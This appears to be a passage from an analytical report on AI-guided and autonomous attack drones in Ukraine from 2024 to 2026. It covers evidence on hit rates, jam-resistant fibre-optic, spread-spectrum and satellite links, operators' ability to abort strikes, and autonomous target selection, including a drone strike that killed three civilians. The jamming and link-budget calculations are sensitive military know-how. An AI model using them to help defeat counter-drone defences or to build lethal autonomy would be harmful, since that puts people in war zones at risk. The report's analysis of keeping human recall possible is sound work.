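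Both samples are small. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 69 to 100 percent for ten hits out of ten, and from about 27 to 73 percent for ten out of twenty. A true rate near 70 percent is just compatible with both results, but they are also compatible with a module that does very well on a test range and no better than a skilled pilot in combat.

The company's later claims are harder to check. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, cites a press release in which its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhniuk, said that the module made strikes two to four times as effective. That multiple is hard to interpret without the starting hit rate, since a fourfold gain is possible only from a rate of 25 percent or less. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* repeats the claim and reports that more than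 50 units use the module. Most of this expansion came after 2024. Anisimova (2025), in *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1*, dates the announcement of mass production to July 2025.

The most influential comparison comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, which says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The table lists this with the other figures.

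| Source | Flown by hand | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%; 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Statement to Reuters; the second figure is a forecast |
| CSIS, main comparison | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| CSIS, FPV operators | 10–15%; 30–50% for skilled pilots | None given | Interviews |
| Jajcay | 43% | None given | One team's sortie records |
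| Abto Software | None given | 80–90% | Maker's specification |
| Nemesis brigade, TFL-1 | None given | About 50% | First 20 combat uses |

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and writes that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, because they see many strikes, but it is weaker evidence than a trial, and the study gives no number of sorties. Some interviewees also sell the modules, and some may have been repeating a shared expectation, because a figure of around 80 percent was already circulating as a prediction in July 2024.

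The CSIS figures also don't fit together well. CSIS says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement. Compared with skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, the improvement is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. The study's claim that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine fits better, because a unit needs an average of five to ten drones per hit at a 10–20 percent hit rate and fewer than 1.5 at 70–80 percent.

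The figures also come without a definition of an attempt. Euromaidan Press notes that a drone that loses its link too early fails before automatic guidance can begin. If, for example, 60 of 100 drones get close enough to lock on and 45 of those hit, the success rate is 75 percent for locked drones but only 45 percent for all launches, which is close to what Nemesis reported. If CSIS's interviewees counted only locked drones for the module's figure but all launches for the other, the comparison overstates the module's benefit.

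Jajcay's record gives a rough ceiling for the benefit of target lock. If it had turned the 31 percent of sorties lost to jamming into hits, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent, within CSIS's range of 70 to 80 percent. But the pilot would have had to find and lock the target before jamming began every time, and the tracker could never have failed. An experienced team's hit rate therefore seems likely to stay well below that range, though an inexperienced team might gain more because guidance also makes up for lack of skill.

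"Success" is a loose term here. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expected these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", so they would probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point. The comparison does not report how often a guided drone hit the wrong object, how many people near the target were hurt, or how often a pilot tried to cancel a strike, so a system that never aborts would score well on it.

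Jamming makes the results of target-lock strikes hard to measure. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which makes target-lock software, told Reuters that his company could not always confirm strikes visually because of the electronic warfare around valuable targets. It was sure of three destroyed tanks and many hits on logistics targets. The same interference will also make it hard to see what a drone hit, so mistaken strikes are likely to be undercounted where target lock is most useful.

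### How many drones, and who decided

The Reuters report of October 2024 shows that adoption was still at an early stage. Kateryna Chernohorenko, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said that several dozen AI systems for drones from Ukrainian manufacturers were on the market, and that the armed forces were buying them and using them in a targeted way in special operations. NORDA Dynamics had sold over 15,000 copies of its software, equal to about 0.4 percent of the country's stated capacity of 4 million drones a year. CSIS gives a similar proportion for 2024, when the military started to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and the country built nearly 2 million drones. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Reuters that both sides were using the technology on a small scale.

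By the end of 2024, there was some support for the premise that commanders will prefer weapons that continue an attack when jammed. Soldiers wanted the modules and the state was paying for them. But more than 99 percent of Ukraine's new drones still came without them. Price alone hardly explains this, since a module cost $50 to $100. The technology was also new, and production and integration took time.

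The position that a human decides each strike comes from CSIS's interviews, and Reuters quotes no official on the question. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews and open sources in *Mapping the MilTech War*. They found that AI was used mostly for terminal guidance, route correction and tracking, while human operators kept control over lethal decisions. According to CSIS, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in 2025, so human control was its forces' practice rather than a statutory limit.

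A Ukrainian officer could truthfully say that a human decided on every target-lock strike, because a pilot picks the target. But this official position is incomplete. The modules were built to work when the link fails, and nobody could then stop a strike in its last ten seconds.

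## Links that survive jamming, 2024 to 2026

A pilot who uses target lock expects to lose the link and lets software finish the attack. The alternative is a link that a jammer cannot break, or can break only when the drone is nearly on its target. Both armies in Ukraine have invested in such links since 2024, mainly to hit more targets. But a link that carries steering commands until the end of the attack can also carry a command to abort.

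### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Militarnyi's *Ptashka Drones Achieves 50 km Range with Successful Fiber Optic Drone Use* explains that the cable carries the operator's commands to the drone and returns video and flight data, all as light. A jammer's radio waves do not affect this signal, however close the drone flies to the jammer. Light travels through 50 km of fibre in a quarter of a millisecond, in which time a drone flying at 100 km/h moves 7 mm. Cameras and electronics add more delay than that, but the operator has video and control until the drone is too close to turn away.

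Kostiuk and colleagues describe fibre-optic drones as heavier, slower and harder to control than radio ones. The lower speed helps an operator abort a strike. At 60 km/h instead of 100, the last 500 m take 30 seconds rather than 18. Even if the extra weight halved the drone's sideways acceleration to 5 m/s², it could still miss the target by 10 m if it started turning 33 m away. The faster, more agile drone needed 39 m.

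Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but struggled to scale up production, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, and Russia expanded its output from November 2024. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before its forces withdrew in March 2025. Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, says in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* that his side had nothing to counter them.

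The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. Kostiuk and colleagues give 10 to 25 km for Russian models, with some reports of 50 or even 65 km. In December 2025 the Ukrainian maker Ptashka Drones announced its first confirmed strikes with 50 km reels, a range the defence ministry called a record for approved drones of that type, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Ptashka smashes strike quadcopter records*. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 km in Russia by November 2026, though this doesn't show that anyone has hit a target at that distance. The same month, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russia was using fibre more on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone.

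The share of drones that now use fibre is harder to establish. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic models make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, but the Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without stating a basis. Delivery figures are firmer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many in under four months of 2026, nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. For Russia, RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) reports that the head of a drone developer claimed a national output of more than 50,000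 a month in September 2025.

Long fibre-optic cables are heavy for small drones. Ordinary coated telecom fibre weighs about 70 g per kilometre, so 10 km weighs 0.7 kg and 50 km weighs 3.5 kg, more than twice the 1.5 kg charge of an ordinary FPV drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War, expected the cable to reduce the Molniya drone's warhead size and range. Fibre is also subject to shortages. Ukraine's defence ministry said the price of fibre had risen and fluctuated by a factor of two to six, and the ministry had to change its contracts so that manufacturers could keep delivering.

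Cables also snag. The Modern War Institute at West Point mentions pictures of Ukrainian treetops littered with them. If a cable breaks, the operator loses both control and video. A drone with no other guidance then probably crashes, but one with target lock as a backup could continue toward its target, and nobody could recall it even though no jammer was involved.

One Russian claim conflicts with this. An air-defence platoon commander quoted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026) said jammers had an even chance of stopping a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone controlled through fibre-optic cable. Jamming might disrupt such a drone's satellite navigation, but it cannot block the control signal in the cable.

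### Hopping and spreading

A radio drone has no cable to snag, and its designers can make the signal harder to jam. With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together many times in a secret order. A jammer that covers 100 channels at once puts only a hundredth of its power into each, a reduction of 20 dB. If it concentrates on ten of them, it disrupts only a tenth of the hops, and error-correcting codes can usually repair the gaps. To follow the hops, a jammer has to find each new frequency before the radio leaves it.

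Shutyi's account shows how much equipment and power it takes to jam many frequencies, even when each drone stays on one. In early 2024, vehicle-mounted jammers were bringing down Russian FPV drones in front of his brigade's pickups. By spring the standard 900 MHz module was no longer enough, because the drones had spread out between 750 and 1,050 MHz. His company needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn, and seven 50-watt modules needed more power than a pickup's generator could supply. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes the drone operators' side as a cat-and-mouse game of exploiting momentary vulnerabilities. Such an opening is long enough to send an abort command, but an operator cannot count on having one in the last seconds before impact.

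The other method, direct-sequence spread spectrum, spreads every bit of a message across the whole channel by combining it with a fast code that both ends share. When the receiver applies the code again, the wanted signal is gathered back together but the jammer's power stays scattered, and a filter then removes most of the jamming. The benefit, called processing gain, equals the channel's bandwidth divided by the data rate. A message sent at a low data rate therefore survives much stronger jamming than one sent at a high rate, and an abort command can be sent very slowly because it contains so few bits.

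### Steering, abort and video compared

Take the drone 10 km from its operator again, with the operator, the drone and the jammer all transmitting at equal power. Each signal has a channel 20 MHz wide, the jammer fills the same channel, and after the receiver has applied the code it needs the wanted signal to be 10 dB stronger than what remains of the jamming. The highest jamming-to-signal ratio that a signal can tolerate, in decibels, is then:

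J/S = 10 log₁₀(bandwidth / data rate) − 10

| Signal | Data rate | Processing gain | J/S tolerated | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 50 kbit/s | 26 dB | 16 dB | About 1.6 km from the jammer |
| Abort command | 100 bit/s | 53 dB | 43 dB | About 70 m from the jammer |
| Video | 2 Mbit/s | 10 dB | 0 dB | When the jammer is stronger than the drone's signal at the operator's receiver |

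If the jammer is beside the target and the drone flies at 100 km/h, steering fails 57 seconds before impact and the abort command fails 2.5 seconds before impact. At 100 bit/s, a 100-bit abort command, including a short code that proves it is genuine, takes one second to send. The operator has to start sending it by the time the drone is about 100 m away, so that it arrives at about 70 m, when the drone can still turn in time.

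A separate abort channel is useful only on a weapon that can continue to its target without an operator steering it. A hand-flown drone that lost its steering link 1.6 km out would probably miss anyway. For the target-lock drone whose uplink failed at 300 m, a separate channel would cut the time when the operator cannot abort the strike from 11 seconds to about 2.5. Such a channel needs very little bandwidth, but the accounts of Ukrainian lock modules from CSIS, Abto and Scroll.media do not describe one.

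These distances depend on assumptions that a battlefield may not meet:

- Real jammers are often stronger than the operator's transmitter. With ten times the power, and the operator still 10 km from the drone, the jammer stops steering at 5 km and the abort command at about 220 m.
- The example assumes free space. Near the ground, hills and buildings weaken the distant operator's signal more than the nearby jammer's.
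- Receivers overload. At 43 dB the jammer's signal is 20,000 times stronger than the abort command, and the code cannot recover a command that the receiver's amplifier has already distorted.

A jammer that has to cover many frequencies is less effective than the one in the example. If it spreads its power evenly over the 300 MHz that Shutyi's company had to cover, only a fifteenth of that power falls in the drone's channel. Steering then works until the drone is about 410 m from the jammer. The abort command works until 18 m, but by then the drone is too close to turn.

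An operator also needs a reason to abort, which usually comes from the video. On the simple link described earlier, the jammer beside the target cut off the commands before the video. Spread spectrum can reverse this order because it helps slow commands far more than fast video. Near the target, the drone and the jammer are almost equally far from the operator, so the jamming-to-signal ratio on the downlink is the jammer's power divided by the drone's. Video at 2 Mbit/s tolerates a ratio of 0 dB, or equal power, so any jammer stronger than the drone's transmitter can cut off the operator's video.

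If the jammer has ten times the drone's power and is 10 km from the operator, the video fails in free space once the drone is 3.2 km from the operator, nearly 7 km short of the target. An abort command would still get through until the drone was about 220 m from the target, so for almost four minutes the operator could call off the strike but would not see the target. In practice the video would usually last longer, because terrain often shields a ground receiver from a ground jammer.

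The drone could send less video. To block pictures sent at 50 kbit/s, the capacity that DARPA planned for in CODE, the jammer would need 40 times the drone's power (16 dB). But these pictures would be coarse snapshots that show the target as it was 56 to 111 m earlier in the flight. Alternatively, somebody else, such as the navigator on Jajcay's team, could watch the target through a reconnaissance drone and tell a pilot who has lost the video to abort.

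### Directional antennas and relays

A directional antenna strengthens signals from one direction and weakens the others. An attacking drone can point one backwards, towards the operator and away from the jammer ahead. If the antenna weakens the jammer by 20 dB relative to the operator, the uplink distances in the table shrink to a tenth, and the operator can steer the drone until it is 160 m from the jammer. The antenna has to keep facing the operator while the drone manoeuvres, which is presumably one reason so many small drones use omnidirectional antennas.

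The same antenna at the operator's end does little to protect the video in the last seconds. Seen from 10 km away, a drone 100 m from a jammer is at most 0.6 degrees from it, so an antenna aimed at the drone also picks up the jammer.

An airborne relay is a second aircraft that passes signals between the operator and the drone. It can maintain line of sight over hills and get much closer to the attack than the operator can. A relay 1 km from the drone, transmitting at the operator's power, delivers a signal 100 times stronger than the operator could from 10 km. This is the same 20 dB gain as the antenna gives, so the operator can again steer the drone until it is about 160 m from the target, or 6 seconds before impact. An abort command would still get through after the drone was too close to turn away.

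A relay helps the video less, because once the drone is beside the jammer, any receiver is about equally far from both. Moving the receiver closer therefore strengthens both signals. The relay may even be exposed to jamming that hills had blocked from the operator's own receiver.

Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian developers of ground robots have tested relay drones to extend the robots' range, but that the enemy detects the relays easily because any two-way radio link can reveal where its transmitters are. If the enemy shoots down the only relay, the operator loses every drone that depends on it. The same developers have tested mesh networks, in which several radios pass messages on for one another, so that losing one need not break the link. Kostiuk and colleagues say that some of these solutions are more mature than others.

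A jammed drone can also fly back to try to regain its link. Matthew Corbett, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a reconnaissance drone that finds a target while jammed, then flies back towards its operator until it can report. An attack drone could do the same to request approval before its attack run, provided that its battery lasted and the target stayed where it was, but it would not have time once its final dive had begun.

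### Satellite terminals and the Volna Kupol Garant

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, avoids most of the problems caused by distance and hills. A drone with a terminal connects to a satellite about 550 km overhead, and its operator can be almost anywhere. The terminal's antenna faces the sky, so a jammer on the ground is mostly outside its beam. The signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel up and down, but the network adds a longer delay. Kostiuk and colleagues give this delay as one reason Ukraine still needs other systems for short-range links.

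According to the same study, Ukraine had as many as 200,000 terminals in October 2025. Its forces mostly use Starlink for communications and data, Cook (2026) writes in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. For strikes up to 125 miles (200 km) behind the front, they use Starshield, a military sister service with heavier encryption. In principle, such a link can carry an abort command until the end of the attack. But trees can block the signal, as they have for Ukrainian ground robots, and a steep dive may tilt the antenna away from the satellite.

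Russia's Volna Kupol Garant gets around the terminal's narrow beam by jamming the satellite instead. According to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026), its dishes point at a passing Starlink satellite and transmit interference, so that the satellite cannot receive signals from ordinary terminals in the area. The satellite is about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so the stronger transmitter drowns out the weaker one, and dishes on trailers can send far more power towards the satellite than a small terminal can. The jamming blocks what the drone transmits, including its video. Commands to the drone use other frequencies and might still arrive, but an internet connection needs replies, so the whole link would probably drop.

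One system has eight dishes on six trailers and costs about $1.5 million. Beskrestnov estimated that it disrupts terminals over about 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 2.5 km. Channel 24's *Россия создает "купол" против Starlink* (2026) reports that Russian outlets claim a radius of 20 km, which would make the area 63 times as large. Both claims may come from the same figure of 20, with kilometres and square kilometres confused. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in late August 2026 that mass production had begun.

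Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, told The Insider that the 20 square kilometres a Volna covers was too little for the price and that a drone could fly around the jammer. A drone can't do that if its target is inside the jammed area, and Anton Zemlianyi, a Ukrainian analyst, expects Russia to put the systems near critical sites first. A drone attacking such a site at 160 km/h would spend its last 56 seconds without a link, compared with 7 seconds for an ordinary jammer that reaches 300 m. So although a Volna protects a region poorly, one placed beside a target can remove the operator's entire chance to abort.

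A drone with no other guidance may crash during those 56 seconds. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* reports that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones can lock onto a target without a live connection. Jamming these drones prevents their operators from calling off the strike but doesn't stop it.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports a Russian war correspondent's claim that about 20 of the systems cover the Novorossiya highway, a supply route through occupied southern Ukraine. Placed end to end, their 5 km-wide circles of coverage would span 100 km of a road more than 500 km long, and the systems would cost $30 million. They are also easy to find because the jamming signal makes each one a "powerful beacon", the analyst Samuel Bendett told The Insider. Channel 24 reports that Ukrainian forces have hit at least three, two in Crimea and one near the Russian resort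 of Gelendzhik. Even so, Bendett and Zemlianyi accept that the system has worked on some parts of the front.

A satellite link can also fail because its provider or a government restricts it. In February 2026 Starlink shut off thousands of stolen and smuggled terminals that Russian forces were using. In October 2026 Ukrainian units began reporting that Starshield connections dropped when a drone flew faster than about 160 km/h. Musk denied responsibility and said that the use of Starshield was up to the US government, which had not commented publicly by mid-November. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports that SpaceX said nothing had changed. *Axios узнал о сорванных операциях ВСУ из-за новых ограничений Starshield* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Axios the faults prevented 10 percent of planned operations on the first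 day, 50 percent on the second and all of them on the third.

If the official's figures are right, most of these drones needed a link to do their job, so losing it ended both the attack and the chance of recall. A speed limit could have a worse effect on a drone that can finish the attack alone. If the drone stays below 160 km/h on the way but exceeds that speed in its final dive, it loses the link just when a late abort would matter. Ukraine has no ready replacement for Starlink on the same scale. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the European network OneWeb expected to supply 5,000 to 10,000 terminals, at most a twentieth of Ukraine's Starlink total.

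### Whether operators call attacks off

There is little public evidence on whether operators use these links to abort strikes. Euromaidan Press, Militarnyi and Cook report deliveries, ranges, failed missions and strikes, but none mentions an operator calling off an attack over a link that had survived jamming. Aborts were not their subject, so the omission doesn't show that operators never abort. Published footage is an even poorer guide. The Atlantic Council used strike videos from Russian war bloggers to study where fibre-optic attacks took place, but such videos leave out attacks that pilots aborted at the last moment.

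Armies that fly fibre-optic drones could produce better evidence. A jammed radio drone's recording may end before the last seconds of an attack, but a fibre-optic drone can send a clear picture until impact. An army that kept these recordings could count how often its pilots turned the drone away, and measure how close it was to the target each time.

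## Drones that find targets without a link, 2025 to 2026

With target lock, a pilot has at least seen the truck or tank that the drone goes on to hit, whereas with autonomous target acquisition nobody has seen it. According to Ukrainian accounts, by autumn 2026 both armies had flown combat missions with drones that could pick a target with no operator connected, and one of these drones had killed three civilians.

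### How a score replaces the pilot's choice

Developers first train the drone's neural network on many labelled pictures of a class of objects, such as trucks or fuel tanks. The drone then flies a programmed route to a search area, where its software checks each camera frame for anything that resembles the class and scores each candidate. If the score passes a threshold, the drone attacks, following the object much as a drone with target lock would.

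The score measures how closely an object resembles the training pictures, not whether an army is using it or who is standing beside it. How often the software picks wrongly also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose an area contains 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones, and the software recognises 90 percent of the military trucks but mistakes 5 percent of the civilian ones for military. On average it flags 4.5 military trucks and 4.75 civilian ones, so a drone that attacks the first truck it flags is slightly more likely to hit a civilian one. With 95 military trucks and 5 civilian ones, the same software picks a civilian truck about once in 340 attacks.

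With a stricter threshold, the software might flag only 0.5 percent of civilian trucks but also only 60 percent of military ones. The share of civilian trucks among its targets in the first area would then fall from 51 to 14 percent, but it would miss two of the five military trucks.

People still make some of the decisions, but they make them before launch.

| Decision | Target lock | Autonomous acquisition without a link |
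|---|---|---|
| What kind of object to attack | Pilot, during the flight | Planners, before launch |
| Where and when to attack | Pilot, during the flight | Planners choose the area and launch time; software picks the moment |
| Which object to hit | Pilot, at the lock | Software |
| Whether bystanders are too close | Pilot, at the lock | Nobody, unless an onboard abort rule covers it |
| Whether to call off the attack | Pilot, if the link holds and the drone accepts the order | Nobody, unless an onboard abort rule covers it |

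Planners' information also goes out of date. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in that time. It is unclear whether the swarm could then hunt for single tanks and still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which allows attacks on a "specific target group". A class as broad as "any armored vehicle" may not qualify as a specific group.

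When no human sees the target before the strike, it is also harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people entered before launch counts towards liability. Those people have taught the software what a category of target looks like, but they have not seen the particular object it will attack. If the drone sends nothing back, they may not be able to establish afterwards what it hit.

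### The test near Bakhmut

The earliest of the Ukrainian cases became public about two years after it happened. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode".

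The humans in this test chose an area and a time but barely specified what kind of target to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy's own summary: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Such an order is tolerable only if the planners are sure that everyone present is an enemy soldier and that this will remain true until the drones arrive.

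Nobody watched the deaths as they happened. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says human-piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss news site Watson, adds that the drones destroyed a truck. If each of these three losses took one drone, the other seven achieved nothing that the reports mention. UNIAN also says it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

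This is better evidence than exists for the Kargu-2 in Libya, because somebody from the industry that supplied the drones says outright that they attacked by themselves. But it is a single account from a man who sells drones, and on a busy front something else could have killed the soldiers whom a later flight found dead. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. In August 2026 Small Wars Journal still described the deaths as unconfirmed.

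### The V2U and Operation Spiderweb

Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition, and according to Just Security, it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator at any stage. This description of the drone's capabilities does not document a particular attack in which the software chose the target. It also comes from Russia's enemy, although Ukraine has had wreckage to examine.

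In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters hidden in trucks attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could continue after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. 24 Канал reports instead that the drones followed a programmed route after the signal dropped and struck targets that planners had already designated. In both accounts, people had chosen which airfields and aircraft to attack, but if Just Security is right, software may have decided which aircraft within a group to hit. Bombers parked on a military airfield are an especially favourable setting for software to choose targets, because there are few civilian objects to confuse with the target and an aircraft on the ground rarely moves in the last minute.

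### The Molniya without an antenna

On 1 July 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister. He said a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. It had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov had seen the same setup in the V2U drone, which he believed Russia was using to train a neural network. He called seeing it on the Molniya "a bad sign" and expected navigation, target search and attack all to become autonomous.

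Other reports from the Zaporizhzhia region in south-eastern Ukraine fit his account. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot down Molniyas with AI components in late June. The news outlet 24 Канал quoted Beskrestnov on 3 July as saying that Russia had begun using them there on a mass scale.

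If a drone has no control antenna, nobody could have recalled it by radio, but software did not necessarily pick its target. A fibre-optic drone needs no control antenna either, although it carries a reel of cable. A Molniya could also fly to fixed coordinates, as a Shahed-136 does, using its camera and computer only to stay on course by comparing the ground with stored pictures. To prove that a drone found its own target, investigators would need to find its target-recognition software.

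Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warns that the new Molniyas may evade early warning from conventional drone detectors. Many of these detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and a drone without a link sends none. People on the ground may therefore have less time to take cover. The attacker also cannot recall such a drone, and defenders cannot stop it by jamming a control link.

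### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a small Molniya, failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the explosion scattered fragments over the area. The fragments killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone exploded near civilians who were sheltering.

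The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet, explains how Ukrainian investigators think the drone worked. An operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, software trained to recognise propane tanks was to find them and choose the point to hit. A human therefore chose the site and the type of object but left the choice of the specific object to software.

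Several findings support different parts of this account. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Together, these findings are strong evidence that nobody was steering or watching. Investigators also found stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to hold its course, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates might carry the same pictures.

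The evidence for target acquisition comes from the drone's object-recognition software. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the code was unencrypted and still readable. Ukrainian officials said it showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack. The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robotics and computer vision.

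The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the identity of the hardware from the newspaper's photographs. The company denied selling the module in Russia but said resellers offer it widely for several hundred dollars. The module alone is weak evidence about targeting, because its computing power can also be used for navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August that it found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom.

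Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of the drones from the attack that had not exploded and were largely intact, each with an Nvidia module inside. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The claim that it carried the same software therefore rests on Ukrainian investigators, who examined its remains but belong to one side in the war. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, presents the finding as what Ukraine believes it can prove. This is still the best-documented case of its kind, because journalists saw similar drones from the attack and the manufacturer identified the part.

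Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the crash the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions can mislead if they suggest that the software targeted the three people. On the published evidence, it was searching for propane tanks, and the fatal error was a flying error: the drone hit a wall on the way. The building may have hidden the tanks, in which case the software had not yet selected a target when the drone crashed.

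### What might have saved them

The published accounts do not examine whether anything could have prevented the deaths after launch, so what follows is inference.

A working link would have made no difference unless an operator was watching. An operator who was watching would probably have seen the building in time to steer around it. But the drone would then have flown on towards the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more of the people sheltering nearby. The link would have saved lives only if the operator had used it to call off the attack.

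The operators were unlikely to abort the strike. They had chosen a petrol station in a city, where civilians were to be expected, and they needed neither a link nor AI to leave it off the target list. The Russian FPV pilot who had a young civilian in view for 15 seconds struck anyway. The Molniya's operators did not have to look at the target, but a human watching might still have made some difference, because people sometimes refuse to strike when they can see who they would hit, and a recording would have shown what the operator knew.

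Supervising a group is also harder than supervising one drone. Suppose six drones flying at 100 km/h reach the last 500 m together. One supervisor has 18 seconds for all six, or 3 seconds each, and the signal delay alone could use up most of those 3 seconds. Six supervisors could manage, but such groups are attractive because they need fewer people.

An onboard abort rule could have helped without a link, depending on what it covered:

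- *A rule to turn away when something blocks the path.* This works only if the software notices the building early enough. A small fixed-wing drone may well need more than the 39 m in which an FPV drone can move 10 m aside. The Molniya failed to get round the building, so it either noticed the wall too late or not at all, and the same failure would have defeated the rule.
- *A rule that keeps the charge safe until the software has found its target and has a clear path to it.* This does not depend on seeing the wall. A drone that crashed early would do so without exploding, and the Molniyas that came down intact that day suggest that people nearby could survive such a crash. Of the three rules, this one would have been the most likely to save the people who died.
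- *A rule to break off if people are close to the target.* The camera can count only people it sees, and people sheltering behind a wall or under a roof may be invisible. If the rule did work, it would stop most attacks on petrol stations, so a force that had chosen one as a target would have little reason to install it.

Only the last of these rules, if it had worked, would have protected people at the station from a drone that cleared the building. The second rule would have prevented an accident on the way to the target but allowed the planned strike.

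### A target inside a human-drawn map

A Swedish test limited the software differently, by having a person decide beforehand where it could look for a target. Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (September 2026) that the drone relied on a human-drawn map, chose its own target and bombed it successfully.

A boundary like this can act as an onboard abort rule if the drone must break off whenever a target lies outside it. The rule needs no radio signal, and software can check a position much more easily than it can judge whether a truck is military, provided that jamming has not disrupted the drone's navigation. A person who knows the ground can also confine the drone to an area with few civilian trucks, as in the earlier example, by leaving out the road to the hospital. The protection depends on that person's knowledge and intentions, and it would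 not have stopped the Zaporizhzhia attack, because whoever programmed that attack would have put the petrol station inside the boundary.

### The scale of use in autumn 2026

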